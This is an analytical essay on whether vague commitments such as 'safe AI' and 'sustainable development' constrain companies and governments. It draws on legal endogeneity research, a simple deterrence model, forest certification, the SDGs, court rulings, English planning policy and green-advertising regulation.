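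In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) asked whether this affected who won. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge considered a structure relevant but never assessed whether it was adequate, mentioned its adequacy without seriously examining it, or said that inadequacy did not matter. In the district courts, where most cases begin, judges deferred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

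Employees did much worse when judges deferred. Krieger and colleagues estimate that an employee with an otherwise even chance of at least a partial victory would have about a 25 per cent chance if the judge deferred to one structure, such as a grievance procedure, and about a 23 per cent chance if the judge examined the structure and found it adequate. An employer therefore gained almost as much from a structure the judge had not examined as from one the judge had examined and found adequate.

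Judges probably did not always decide for the employer first and then mention the procedure to justify it. The pattern held when Krieger and colleagues compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. It also held for requests to end a case before trial, when judges are not supposed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. Krieger and colleagues admit, though, that written opinions cannot rule out the possibility that judges used the procedure to justify decisions they had already made.

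Some of the structures were useful. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers appointed more women and members of minorities as managers when somebody held them accountable for meeting goals and timetables, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. An employer could mention either kind of programme in court, and a judge who asked only whether a programme existed would not notice that one kind worked better.

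*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), on ethics work inside technology companies, concludes that AI policy is also subject to legal endogeneity. It draws on Waldman's account of US privacy law, where unclear legislation let companies' lawyers and compliance experts define what the law meant. In AI, the structure might be a safety committee or a safety framework, which is a published document explaining which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A regulator will learn little about whether anyone followed the framework by checking that it exists, but can use it against the company by comparing it with the company's test results and release decisions, much as *Operational Agency* proposes to do with safety logs.

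### Seven conditions for a loophole

A phrase has a loophole when its meaning is open enough that its user can do what most of its audience thought it ruled out, without facing consequences. Suppose a company has promised safe AI, and most people who heard the promise assumed it would test its models for months. The company now wants to release a model after a week of testing. It could do so without facing consequences, and still benefit from the promise, under the following conditions.

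1. Reasonable readings of the phrase disagree about the act. If the model gave anyone who asked clear instructions for making nerve gas, no reasonable person would call it safe, and the company would have no convenient reading to choose. Reasonable people could disagree about a model that had passed a week of tests.

2. The company alone chooses the reading. A landlord who may keep part of a deposit for damage beyond "fair wear and tear" will probably find more damage if nobody else inspects the flat. If an independent inspector decides, the landlord has to consider what the inspector will think.

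3. The company can choose after the fact. In January it does not know which reading will suit it in June. If it has to announce in January that "safe" means six months of testing, it may regret this when a rival releases something better in May. Courts also interpret words after the fact, but a defendant does not get to choose the court's answer.

4. Outsiders cannot observe the result. If only the company knows which tests it ran and how the model did, nobody else can show that it fell short on any reading. The judges in Edelman's sample trusted employers' structures most when they had to rule on something they could not see.

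5. No opposed party can complain and obtain a remedy. An injured cyclist has a reason to sue and may win money. People who object to a week of testing can write angry articles, but these do not oblige the company to test for longer, and a US court may dismiss a general promise as "puffery", meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

6. The company can withdraw the phrase cheaply. A promise that a company can delete on the morning of a release will not restrain it that afternoon. If deleting the promise would cost it an important customer or a licence, it might prefer to go on testing.

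7. The phrase wins trust that delays stricter rules. An empty promise that nobody believes leaves the public about where it would have been without one. But if legislators postpone a testing law for two years because the company sounds responsible, the public loses two years of protection.

Vague wording is only one reason a company can escape a commitment. It allows conflicting readings, and the company can choose among them. But a company can also break a precise promise to run 500 tests if nobody can see how many it ran or if nobody can make it run the rest, and it can delete the promise altogether. Replacing "safe" with "500 tests" would prevent the company from choosing a convenient reading, but not from escaping the promise in these other ways.

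### A simple model

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these conditions interact. It assumes that the company cares only about money and compares average gains and losses.

Let G be what the company gains from an act that some people think its promise forbids. Let d be the chance that outsiders detect the act, s the share of reasonable readings that condemn it, and L the penalty if an interpreter adopts one of those readings. If the interpreter is equally likely to adopt any reasonable reading, the company can expect to lose d × s × L on average. It refrains when

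d × s × L > G.

Suppose the early release would earn the company an extra $100 million.

| Situation | d | s | L | Expected penalty | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most readings condemn the release | 0.5 | 0.8 | $1 billion | $400 million | Waits |
| Few readings condemn it | 0.5 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $50 million | Releases |
| A precise rule forbids it | 0.5 | 1 | $1 billion | $500 million | Waits |
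| The company picks the reading | 0.5 | 0 | $1 billion | $0 | Releases |
| A precise rule forbids it, but nobody can detect it | 0 | 1 | $1 billion | $0 | Releases |
| A precise rule forbids it, but the penalty is small | 0.5 | 1 | $150 million | $75 million | Releases |

With a penalty of $1 billion and an even chance of detection, the company waits whenever more than a fifth of the readings prohibit the release. The phrase can therefore be quite vague and still bind. If the company picks the reading, however, s falls to zero if even one reasonable reading permits the release.

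A more precise rule can raise s no higher than 1. If d × L is less than G, as in the table's last two rows, the company will release the model even under the clearest possible rule. Critics who want better definitions should therefore first check whether anybody can detect a violation and how much the company would lose if caught.

Edelman's findings also fit the model. Suppose most readings condemn the release, so s is 0.8 and the company would wait. It then spends $5 million on a safety committee that never delays anything. The committee impresses the judge, who becomes much less likely to find the company careless, so s in effect falls to 0.1 and the expected penalty drops from $400 million to $50 million. After subtracting that penalty and the cost of the committee, the company can expect to make $45 million from the early release.

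A company's ability to withdraw a phrase also limits how much the phrase can bind it. If deleting the promise before the release would free the company from any penalty and cost only $30 million in bad publicity, the company will delete it and keep $70 million, however large the penalty for breaking the promise would have been. In general, a promise that costs $30 million to withdraw cannot prevent any act worth more than $30 million to the company. The effect of misplaced trust is harder to put into the formula because it comes from what other people fail to do. A regulator who feels reassured may never ask for the inspections or penalties that would raise d and L.

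A vague standard can also restrain a company too much. If s were 0.25, the expected penalty would be $125 million and the company would wait, even though three quarters of reasonable readings would allow the release. The delay might needlessly deprive patients of a useful medical system, for example. A court ruling would reduce this problem, since s would then be close to 0 or 1 in similar cases.

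The model leaves out, among other things, that judges do not pick readings at random, that some managers would keep a promise because they believed in it, and that shame might restrain others. But somebody who fully trusts the managers does not need the promise to bind them.

### The cost of deciding afterwards

Rules typically cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what companies must do. But standards cost more to use, because each company has to guess what they require and a judge or regulator then has to examine each case. If this expense led regulators to examine only a few cases, even a well-designed standard would lose much of its effect.

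Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how often cases arise. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. They cost the same after 100 cases. If five companies each release four advanced models a year, it will take five years to reach 100, and by then many rules about testing would be out of date. For such releases, a standard may well be cheaper. For something that happens thousands of times a day, such as posting computer-generated pictures online, a rule would soon be cheaper.

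Schuett and colleagues defend principles for AI on similar grounds. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They want close oversight because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. But they also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and regulators like that will struggle to oversee anyone closely. They therefore want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. Until regulators have that capacity, a principle may leave companies with much of the freedom they had before.

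The delay is a bigger problem than the expense. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements they can learn cheaply than with a standard that gets its content only after they act. Reasonable care works for motorists partly because accidents are common and most do limited damage, so courts learn from many small mistakes. AI failures could be disasters, and litigating a series of them would be an unacceptable way to establish what "safe AI" means.

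A penalty also cannot exceed what the company owns. The disaster in the earlier invented example would cost $500 billion, but a company worth $50 billion could lose only that much. Even if a court were certain to condemn the release afterwards, the company would have to consider only a tenth of the risk. For harms on this scale, the model's L is too small, and somebody has to interpret "safe" before the release. An agency of the kind Hart described could do this by specifying the necessary tests or by examining each AI model.

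### Obeying only the letter

Precise rules can fail too, because people can obey them without doing what the lawmakers wanted. Someone who wheels a cart carrying a huge loudspeaker into Hart's park may obey the ban on vehicles while ruining the peace and quiet it was meant to protect.

Even a clear word may not settle how a rule applies. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made this point in reply to Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. In Fuller's example, which Schauer (2008) retells, some patriots want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it would not run anybody over or make any noise. The example suggests that people cannot apply even a clear word sensibly without asking what the rule is for. Hart was also wary of definitions that settle future cases "in the dark", including cases that lawmakers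 would have exempted if they had thought of them.

Schuett and colleagues worry that specific rules for AI would lead to a "box-ticking attitude". For example, a regulator might require every model to refuse 500 listed questions about weapons. A company could train its model to refuse exactly those questions, and the model might still answer them if they were reworded. The rule would satisfy critics of vague language, because everyone could agree on whether the company had complied, but the model would be hardly any safer.

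This is a good reason not to rely on rules alone. It is a weaker reason to prefer the general phrase by itself, since a company that would cheat on 500 questions would probably be no stricter if it could define "safe" as it liked. Some rules are also hard to follow to the letter while defeating their purpose. As Hart pointed out, it does not matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as everyone can tell which side is the right one. A deadline for publishing test results is a little like this. The exact day is arbitrary, but a company that misses it cannot claim to have met it under a different interpretation.

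A regulator could combine the two by making the 500 questions a minimum and keeping the power to judge a model unsafe even if it refuses them all. The judges in the tugboat case did something similar when they told the owners that following common practice was not enough. But the regulator would have to use this power. The judges in Edelman's sample could have asked whether a grievance procedure worked, and often did not. Krieger and colleagues want judges to check whether a structure is adequate, whether the employer applies it even-handedly and whether it prevents discrimination. For an AI model, the regulator could test it on another 500 questions that the company has not seen.

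## What "sustainable development" changed in practice

"Sustainable development" has been in wide use for almost forty years, long enough to check the three positions against what people did with it. If the phrase bound nobody, the companies and governments that adopted it should have carried on much as before. If its openness was useful, arguments about its meaning should sometimes have led to decisions that somebody didn't want. If the surrounding rules matter most, its effects should have varied with who interpreted it and what happened to people who fell short.

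### What companies put in their reports

The New Zealand Business Council for Sustainable Development was a group of chief executives whose companies could join only by invitation. Its chair said that it believed in "actions not words". After reading what the council and its members had written, Milne, Tregidga and Walton reversed the slogan in the title of their paper, *Words Not Actions! The Ideological Role of Sustainable Development Reporting*.

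Three researchers read the council's speeches, newsletters and press releases, mostly from 1999 to 2002. They also read the reports that eight member companies, including an electricity generator, a fishing company and a courier firm, issued in 2001 on their economic, social and environmental performance. Two of the researchers read the company reports separately, picked out the key statements about sustainable development and compared their lists. They then compared these statements with the council's own documents and found the same four themes in both, often in very similar words.

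The companies described sustainable development as a balance between economic, social and environmental goals, as good for profits, as a journey, and as something they were already doing. These descriptions made it hard to say that a company had failed. Mighty River Power, an electricity generator, wrote that its journey had no defined end point, so it could not be faulted for failing to reach one. Some companies admitted that their aims could conflict, but they rarely explained which aim they had compromised.

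Sanford, the fishing company, reported how much of each resource it used per unit of output. If a fishing company cuts its fuel per ton of fish by 20 per cent but lands 50 per cent more fish, it becomes more efficient while burning 20 per cent more fuel in total. Milne and colleagues accept that figures like Sanford's are accurate, but object that the company chose a measure that lets growth count as environmental progress. An AI company could similarly report progress if it halved the rate at which its chatbot gives dangerous answers while its number of users tripled, even though the total number of dangerous answers would rise by 50 per cent.

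The council's reading of the phrase also became less demanding. In its slides from 2000, the council mentioned ecological limits and warned that two more planets would be needed for everyone to live at American standards. Such statements later disappeared, and by 2005 the council was saying that economic growth would itself provide a platform for investment in society and the environment. This is better evidence of appropriation than the slogans, because the members kept the phrase but dropped the part of its meaning that might have restrained them.

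Still, eight early reports from one small country are a small sample, and Milne and colleagues did not compare them with reports by companies that never used the phrase. They also say that they oppose the council's views and that others might read the same texts differently. The biggest limitation is that they studied the language of the reports and did not measure anyone's emissions before and after joining the council, so they cannot show that joining changed nothing.

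Companies that joined the council did make one specific pledge, to publish a report within three years. Each company could decide for itself what sustainable development meant, but it had to publish something that others could criticise. The auditors of one electricity company's report advised the company to set specific objectives and explain how it would measure them. New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an official watchdog, called the council's version of sustainability "weak" and thought it would only slow the damage. Defenders of contested concepts hope for this kind of argument. But the companies were free to ignore the commissioner's reading, and the council's later statements moved further from it.

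### Certification and the companies' motives

Robinson draws a more hopeful lesson from corporate hypocrisy, arguing that accusations of greenwashing created a need for ways to check whether a product was really green. At first, companies labelled their own products. Over the following decade, many joined organised certification schemes, often alongside campaign groups they had been fighting for years.

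Robinson thinks that public pressure forced companies into this, but that they then had a selfish reason to make the standards credible. A label helps a company compete only if customers trust it, and they are more likely to trust it if the process behind it is open, with experts reviewing it and campaigners taking part. He concludes that the effects of the standards are "to some degree independent" of the companies' intentions. For example, a timber company that cares only about sales still has to protect the forest if it would otherwise lose its certificate.

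He admitted that certification does not guarantee good practice, and in 2004 he had few results to go on. Forestry now offers a better test. Campaigners, timber traders and others set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments at the Earth Summit failed to agree on a forest treaty. The FSC wants forest management to be environmentally appropriate, socially beneficial and economically viable. That aim is about as vague as the Brundtland definition, but the FSC also has detailed standards. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024) explains that certified companies close off old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers' families other meat and have rangers patrol the forest. A certificate lasts five years, and outside auditors check compliance every year.

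The same study used 1.3 million photographs from automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in western equatorial Africa. The cameras recorded more mammals in the certified concessions than in the others. The difference was greatest for animals heavier than 10 kilograms and for threatened species such as forest elephants and gorillas. One would expect this if closing roads keeps hunters out, because hunters who use logging roads mostly kill larger animals.

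The comparison could exaggerate the benefit if hunters just moved. Suppose ten hunters work in each of two neighbouring concessions. One company gets certified and blocks its roads, and four of the hunters there move next door. The certified concession now has six hunters and the other has fourteen, so the certified one looks much better, but the forest still has twenty hunters.

An older evaluation, *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (2015), compared villages in certified concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with similar villages in uncertified ones. Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and air pollution by 31 per cent. However, it had no clear effect on fires, and the certified areas developed more gaps inside otherwise continuous forest.

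These results are encouraging for Robinson, but they don't fully test his claim about motives. Companies choose whether to apply for certification, and a manager who cares about gorillas may be more likely both to apply and to protect them. Matching similar villages only partly solves this problem, because it can't account for what managers care about. A better test would be a company with indifferent managers that applied only because its largest customer insisted on a certificate. If that company's forest also improved, we could credit the standard.

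The phrase "sustainable development" contributed to this only indirectly. It encouraged companies to make green claims, which critics could call hypocritical, and that criticism helped to produce the certification schemes. (Some governments have since restricted general green claims in advertising, which should make an audited label more valuable.) But closed roads and rangers would probably protect elephants just as well if the certificate said "well-managed forest".

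### Seventeen goals for governments

In 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets, most of them for 2030. This was the most detailed attempt so far to define "sustainable development" in terms governments could measure. In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published a review of more than 3,000 studies from between 2016 and April 2021 to find out whether the goals had changed politics.

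The reviewers looked for three kinds of effect. A discursive effect is a change in how people talk, such as a minister citing the goals in a speech. A normative effect is a change in law or policy because of the goals. An institutional effect is a new or reorganised department, committee or programme. The reviewers used "transformative" only for cases where all three occurred throughout a political system.

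Most of the effects the reviewers found were on how people talked about sustainable development. By then, 176 countries had presented voluntary reports at a UN forum on their progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, and many cities and companies had adopted the goals' language. Some governments had reorganised a little. Germany, for example, encouraged its ministries to consult one another about the goals. But the reviewers found hardly any evidence that governments had moved substantial amounts of money, and governments tended to pick the goals that supported what they were already doing. Paraguay had adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the goals existed and never merged the two. South Africa's energy plan, which came four years after the goals, still expected coal to supply 59 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030.

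This is close to what critics of "sustainable development" would have predicted, but there were exceptions. Cities were often more ambitious than national governments, and a few local governments changed their budgets. In several countries, campaigners used the goals to hold officials to their commitments and sometimes to counter powerful interests. Having an official text to quote helped these campaigners, even though no court would enforce it.

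Many of the studies assumed that the goals caused any progress towards them after 2015. This would exaggerate the goals' effect, since some governments would have made the same changes anyway, which makes it more striking that the reviewers found so little. On the other hand, research published in 2020 or 2021 often describes events from a year or more earlier, and governments may have needed more time to rewrite their laws. The reviewers also relied mainly on work in English and had little information about local government and the poorest countries.

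Three of the reviewers, Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), later introduced seven newer studies in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?* The studies provide evidence that people have tried to build the goals into national, local and international institutions, with large differences between places. This is a little more positive than the 2022 review, although trying to build a goal into an institution does not necessarily mean funding it.

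Hickmann and colleagues also describe a backlash, most visibly in Argentina and in the United States under President Trump's second administration. Like the renaming of the AI safety institutes, the backlash is mild evidence that the phrase had some substance, though its opponents may have objected more to the UN than to any particular goal.

### Whether targets cured the vagueness

Some of the 169 targets are much clearer than the Brundtland definition. One is to bring maternal deaths below 70 per 100,000 live births worldwide by 2030. If the figure is 200, no government can reinterpret the target to claim it was met. But another target, to achieve "the sustainable management and efficient use of natural resources" by 2030, has a deadline and is still vague.

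UN statisticians attached indicators to each target. One indicator for natural resources is the weight of raw materials that a country's consumption requires, measured per person and per dollar of output. Suppose a country's population stays the same while its economy grows by 20 per cent and its use of raw materials by 10 per cent. Materials per person have risen by 10 per cent, but materials per dollar have fallen by about 8 per cent. The finance minister can cite the fall and the environmental campaigner the rise. The indicator is a real improvement because it narrows their disagreement to two numbers that both can check, but they still don't agree on whether the country is using its resources sustainably.

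Measurement has improved. According to the United Nations' *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026), only half of the indicators had data a decade ago, and now nearly all do. Of the 139 targets for which the UN can identify a trend, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly and 15 per cent have gone backwards since 2015. However, "moderate progress" may not be enough to reach a target on time. WAME 2030's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a stricter estimate, from a UN-backed research network, that the world will meet only 16 per cent of the targets by the deadline.

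Nobody could have produced such figures for "sustainable development" in 1987. In the simple model of a company deciding whether to break a promise, the targets raised the chance that outsiders would notice a failure and agree that it was one, but left the penalty close to zero. The goals are not legally binding, and governments report on their own progress voluntarily. The maternal mortality target also applies to the world as a whole, so each government can blame the others for a rate that the United Nations reports is still nearly three times the target.

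The numerical targets also did not settle what to do when two goals conflict. One target calls for economic growth of at least 7 per cent a year in the least developed countries. At that rate, an economy grows to about 2.8 times its size in 15 years, so environmental damage per unit of output would have to fall by almost two-thirds to keep total damage constant. Some researchers think the growth goal may be incompatible with some of the targets for water, climate, oceans and land. The 2022 review found that governments in both rich and poor countries mostly put the social and economic goals first, as they had long done. Governments could therefore still favour the goals that suited them, much as they could choose a convenient meaning of "sustainable development" before 2015.

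### What judges did with the phrase

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, first dealt with sustainable development in a case about dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, partly because it feared damage to wildlife and drinking water. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute on its own territory and in 1992 diverted most of the river into it. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

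In 1997 the judges ruled that both sides had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force. They wrote that the concept of sustainable development expressed the need to reconcile economic development with protecting the environment. This meant that the two countries should "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the power plant and settle on a satisfactory amount of water to release into the old river bed.

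The phrase seems to have helped the judges apply the environmental standards of the 1990s to a treaty from the 1970s. But the treaty already required the parties to protect nature and water quality, so the judges might have reached the same result without it. They also did not specify an amount of water. Slovakia complained to the court in 1998 that Hungary was not carrying out the judgment. When it withdrew the complaint in 2017, the court had still not set an amount. The case is a disappointing example of countries agreeing to terms before defining them. They had an open-ended term and an instruction to negotiate, but nobody decided the matter when the negotiations failed.

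One of the judges, Christopher Weeramantry, went further, writing separately that sustainable development was a legal principle and not just a concept. The court came closer to this view in July 2025. In a unanimous opinion on what states must do about climate change, it treated sustainable development as one of several principles that help to interpret the climate treaties and other international law.

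The opinion's stricter requirements came from other rules. Customary international law obliges states to take care that activities under their control do not seriously harm the environment, and the Paris Agreement requires them to prepare increasingly ambitious climate plans. The judges thought a state could break the law by failing to act against emissions, for instance by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels. That view might matter a good deal in later lawsuits, although the opinion is only advisory. In neither case did the judges forbid anything simply because it was not sustainable development.

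### England's planning presumption

In England the phrase became part of an instruction to the officials who approve new buildings. From 2012 the *National Planning Policy Framework*, which contains the government's policies for such decisions, included a "presumption in favour of sustainable development", which lawyers often call the "tilted balance" (Anthony Collins, *Revised NPPF introduces stronger presumption in favour of sustainable development*).

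Normally, an official might weigh the benefits of a housing estate against the harm it would do and refuse permission if the harm was greater. Where the presumption in favour of sustainable development applied, the official was supposed to approve the estate unless the harm "significantly and demonstrably" outweighed the benefits. The presumption could apply if the council's policies were out of date, if it could not show that it had enough land for five years of housing, or if too few homes had been built in its area. Because builders largely decide how fast to build, a council could approve plenty of homes and still find it harder to refuse the builders' next application if they built too slowly.

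The word "sustainable" could still have some effect on decisions, because officials had to weigh environmental harm. An earlier draft of the *National Planning Policy Framework* told councils to promote a "sustainable pattern of development" that would meet local needs, match growth to infrastructure, improve the environment and limit climate change. But when these aims conflicted, the tilted balance favoured building.

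The government replaced the framework on 17 August 2026, when it also published *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system* (2026). The new version keeps a presumption in favour of sustainable development, but its strength now depends mainly on where the site is. *The revised NPPF* (Dehon, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by planning barristers, sets out the new tests.

| Site | Starting point | What can reverse it |
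|---|---|---|
| Where the old tilted balance applied, before August 2026 | Approve | Harm that "significantly and demonstrably" outweighs the benefits |
| Inside a town, village or other settlement | Approve | Harm that substantially outweighs the benefits |
| Outside a settlement, for listed kinds of development | Approve | Harm that substantially outweighs the benefits |
| Outside a settlement, for most other development | Refuse | Exceptional circumstances in which the benefits substantially outweigh the harm |

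Suppose officials could score benefits and harm, and "substantially" meant by at least half. An estate inside a village has benefits of 10 and harm of 12. An official who weighed the two equally would refuse it, but under the new rule it gets permission because the harm is below 15. A better estate just outside the village has benefits of 12 and harm of 10. The same official would approve it, but under the new rule it is refused, unless it is one of the listed kinds, because its benefits are below 15. Real officials don't use such scores, and they have to judge what margin counts as substantial.

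The new rule therefore helps builders in some places and stops them in others. Dehon and colleagues call it a tilted balance "on steroids" with "a sting in its tail". Planning Portal's *Government publishes latest NPPF with new strategic sites policy* (2026) is more cautious and says the practical effect of the new wording will depend on how decision-makers interpret it.

The barristers expect plenty of arguments about that. One of the listed kinds of development is housing within a reasonable walking distance of a well-connected station. The framework specifies how many trains an hour a well-connected station needs and defines a reasonable distance as around 800 metres or around ten minutes' walk. But it is unclear whether to measure the 800 metres in a straight line or along the path, and how much extra distance "around" allows. Some sites also straddle a settlement's boundary, so officials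 may have to apply both presumptions to one estate. These questions are narrower than what "sustainable" means, and a few appeals could probably settle most of them.

The framework also limits how far councils can demand more for nature. By law, most new developments in England must leave wildlife habitats at least 10 per cent better off on an official measure. Guildford, a town south-west of London, adopted a plan in 2023 that requires 20 per cent. Under the framework, officials are to give "no weight" to such general local requirements, though councils can still ask for more on specific sites if they can justify it. Dehon and colleagues think this is likely to end up in court. But the framework also requires nest boxes for swifts in most cases and gives councils more freedom to set energy standards for new homes.

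Of these uses of the phrase, England's probably affects decisions most directly, because officials must take it into account and builders can appeal if they are refused permission. But the effect comes almost entirely from the tests attached to the phrase. In a December 2025 letter, the housing minister at MHCLG, the ministry responsible for planning, described the main change as "a permanent presumption in favour of suitably located development". If the government deleted "sustainable" from the framework and kept the tests, officials would presumably approve the same houses.

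The presumption also mostly restrains those who might refuse permission. A similar rule for AI might require a regulator to allow the release of any new model unless its dangers substantially outweighed its benefits. The developer could still call this a commitment to safe and beneficial AI, and the rule would have legal force, but it would bind the regulator more than the developer.

### The missing comparison

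Nobody can observe the same forty years without the phrase, so all these effects are partly guesses. Some things would have improved anyway, and it is easy to credit the phrase with them by mistake. The United Nations reports that since 2015 internet access has risen from 40 to 74 per cent of the world's population, and that nearly a billion people have gained safely managed drinking water. People would have bought smartphones without the Sustainable Development Goals, though the goals may well have helped with the water.

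Suppose a country was destroying 100 square kilometres of forest a year when it adopted the phrase "sustainable development", and 70 a year a decade later. If the annual loss was already falling by 2 square kilometres each year, it would have reached 80 anyway, so at most 10 of the 30 can be attributed to the phrase. The share may be smaller still if the price of timber fell. Environmental protection was also well under way before the Brundtland definition of 1987. A US law of 1969 already referred to the needs of "present and future generations", in almost the same words.

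It would also be a mistake to blame the phrase for everything that got worse. Global temperatures in 2025 were 1.43°C above pre-industrial levels, but without the phrase the world might be hotter still. It might also have adopted a better phrase, or put the same effort into stricter treaties. Governments signed one such treaty, the Montreal Protocol, a few months after the Brundtland report came out. It set dates and percentages for cutting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and governments have since phased out almost all of those chemicals. But relatively few firms made them, and companies had found substitutes, so the protocol's success may not show what a precise treaty could have done about poverty or fossil fuels.

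Comparing uses of the phrase avoids some of this difficulty. The New Zealand companies, the governments that adopted the goals and the English planners all used nearly the same words, so the words alone cannot explain why the planners had to change their decisions and the others mostly did not. The obvious difference is that someone could overrule the planners. The forestry results are consistent with this, since auditors could withdraw a company's certificate.

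This comparison is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because the cases differ in other ways too. An auditor can see whether a company has blocked a road, and a planning inspector can measure the distance to a station, but it is much harder to tell whether a government has done enough for future generations. People may have attached rules to "sustainable development" mainly where its requirements were easy to check or where few powerful people objected. If so, adding an auditor to judge something harder, such as whether an advanced AI system is safe, might achieve less than it did in the forests.

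## Whether courts and regulators can hold a company to general words

Forest auditors inspect only the companies that invite them, but courts and regulators can judge whether a developer has kept its safety promises without the developer's consent. Before they can punish a false promise, they have to establish what it meant. In the United States, this gives companies a reason to use appealing language that promises as little as possible.

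### Puffery

US courts treat such general language as puffery, so a café can advertise the best coffee in town without proving it. If it advertises beans roasted that morning but uses last month's, its customers have a case, because when the beans were roasted is a question of fact.

In 2017 a federal appeals court applied this idea to a company's statements about its ethics, in a case a union pension fund brought against the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. The company had got into trouble in 2006 because its investigators had used deception to obtain the phone records of directors and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, then publicly promoted its code of conduct. He resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had broken the code himself, partly through inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and the pension fund argued that the company had deceived investors by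 praising its own ethics.

The judges ruled for Hewlett-Packard. They thought a code of ethics describes how people should behave and does not claim that everyone behaves that way. They also worried that the opposite ruling would turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code into securities fraud. That worry seems fair, since many companies would then scrap their codes, some of which probably do some good.

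The ruling also gives lawyers a reason to steer companies away from specific promises and toward general words. Suppose two AI developers both cut their testing from six months to a week. One had told investors that it was building safe and beneficial AI, and the other had told them that it tested every model for six months. The second developer has said something false and may have to pay for it, while the first has only expressed an aspiration.

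This protection has limits. Some courts treat a general reassurance as a factual statement if the company gave it in response to a specific worry, for example after an accident. The puffery defense also covers only liability for what a company says. If a model hurts somebody, the victim can still sue for negligence, regardless of what the company promised.

### Two answers to green claims

Regulators have faced the same problem in advertisements for green products. The US Federal Trade Commission publishes the Green Guides, which explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to environmental claims. When it revised them in 2012, it told marketers not to call a product "eco-friendly" without qualification, because customers read many different benefits into the word and hardly any seller could prove them all.

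The FTC gave no guidance on "sustainable" because, after surveying consumers, it decided that it lacked a sufficient basis for useful advice. Consumers couldn't tell from the word alone that it referred to the environment, as they could with the other claims in the survey. A "sustainable" chair, for example, might just be one that lasts. In December 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it should reconsider.

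Sellers who use the word are still subject to the law on deception, which is stricter about ambiguity than the law of puffery. Under the FTC's policy, if reasonable customers take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, even if it later says it meant the other. But the FTC has to bring a case and show how customers understood the particular advertisement, which takes time and money, and it can bring only a limited number of cases.

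The European Union went further in Directive 2024/825, which member states must apply from 27 September 2026. The directive bans generic environmental claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for instance by holding the EU Ecolabel. Sellers can also avoid the ban by explaining the claim clearly and prominently in the same place. "Climate-friendly packaging" is a generic claim, but a seller can say that the packaging factory runs entirely on renewable energy, if true, because that claim is specific.

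The directive is particularly strict about "sustainable". According to its preamble, words such as "sustainable" and "responsible" also cover social matters, so a seller cannot justify them by environmental performance alone. The directive also requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to publish a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and dates, and to have an independent expert check its progress regularly.

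Because people disagree about what "sustainable" means, the FTC gave no advice on the word, which left its own lawyers to prove deception one advertisement at a time. The EU responded to the same disagreement by requiring sellers to prove their claims. It is too early to know how well the EU's approach works, and some companies may keep quiet about real improvements because proving them is too expensive.

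### What an equivalent rule for "safe AI" would need

The duty to explain a claim where it appears would be the easiest part to copy. A company could advertise its "safest model yet" only if it explained the claim, for example by adding that the model gave dangerous instructions in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, compared with 5 for the previous model. Readers would then know that "safest" referred to this test, not to privacy or mass unemployment.

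An AI equivalent of the Ecolabel would be much harder to find. A paint manufacturer can send a tin to a laboratory, and later tins will have the same formula. An AI company may change its model a month after the test, and its customers will use the model for things the testers never tried. A certificate would have to cover one version of the model and stated uses, and expire when the company made a significant change. Since tests of a model's behaviour may not prove it safe, the certificate might have to report only which tests the model passed.

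The rule about promises may be the most useful. "We will build safe and beneficial AGI" is a claim about the future, like "we will be carbon neutral by 2040". Under a similar rule, a developer could advertise the aim only if it published a plan with dated targets and paid an outside expert to check them. But the expert would need access to unreleased models, and a company that controlled this access could influence the result.

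Consumer law is also limited to what sellers tell customers, whereas AI companies make many of their general promises to legislators, employees and investors, in charters, speeches and official forms. An American law against unproven safety claims in political speeches would probably fail, because the US Constitution protects political speech far more strongly than advertising. Most importantly, a company could comply by no longer talking about safety, then release the same model after the same week of tests. The public would be less likely to trust it by mistake, which might make stricter laws more popular, but the rule would constrain only what the company advertises.

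### OpenAI's mission in its tax forms

Charity law can reach further, because a charity has to use its money for its stated purpose. General words about that purpose may therefore have a legal effect that a slogan lacks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and it describes its mission each year on a public form it files with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected the wording from the forms for 2016 to 2024 and points out that the IRS can use that wording to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

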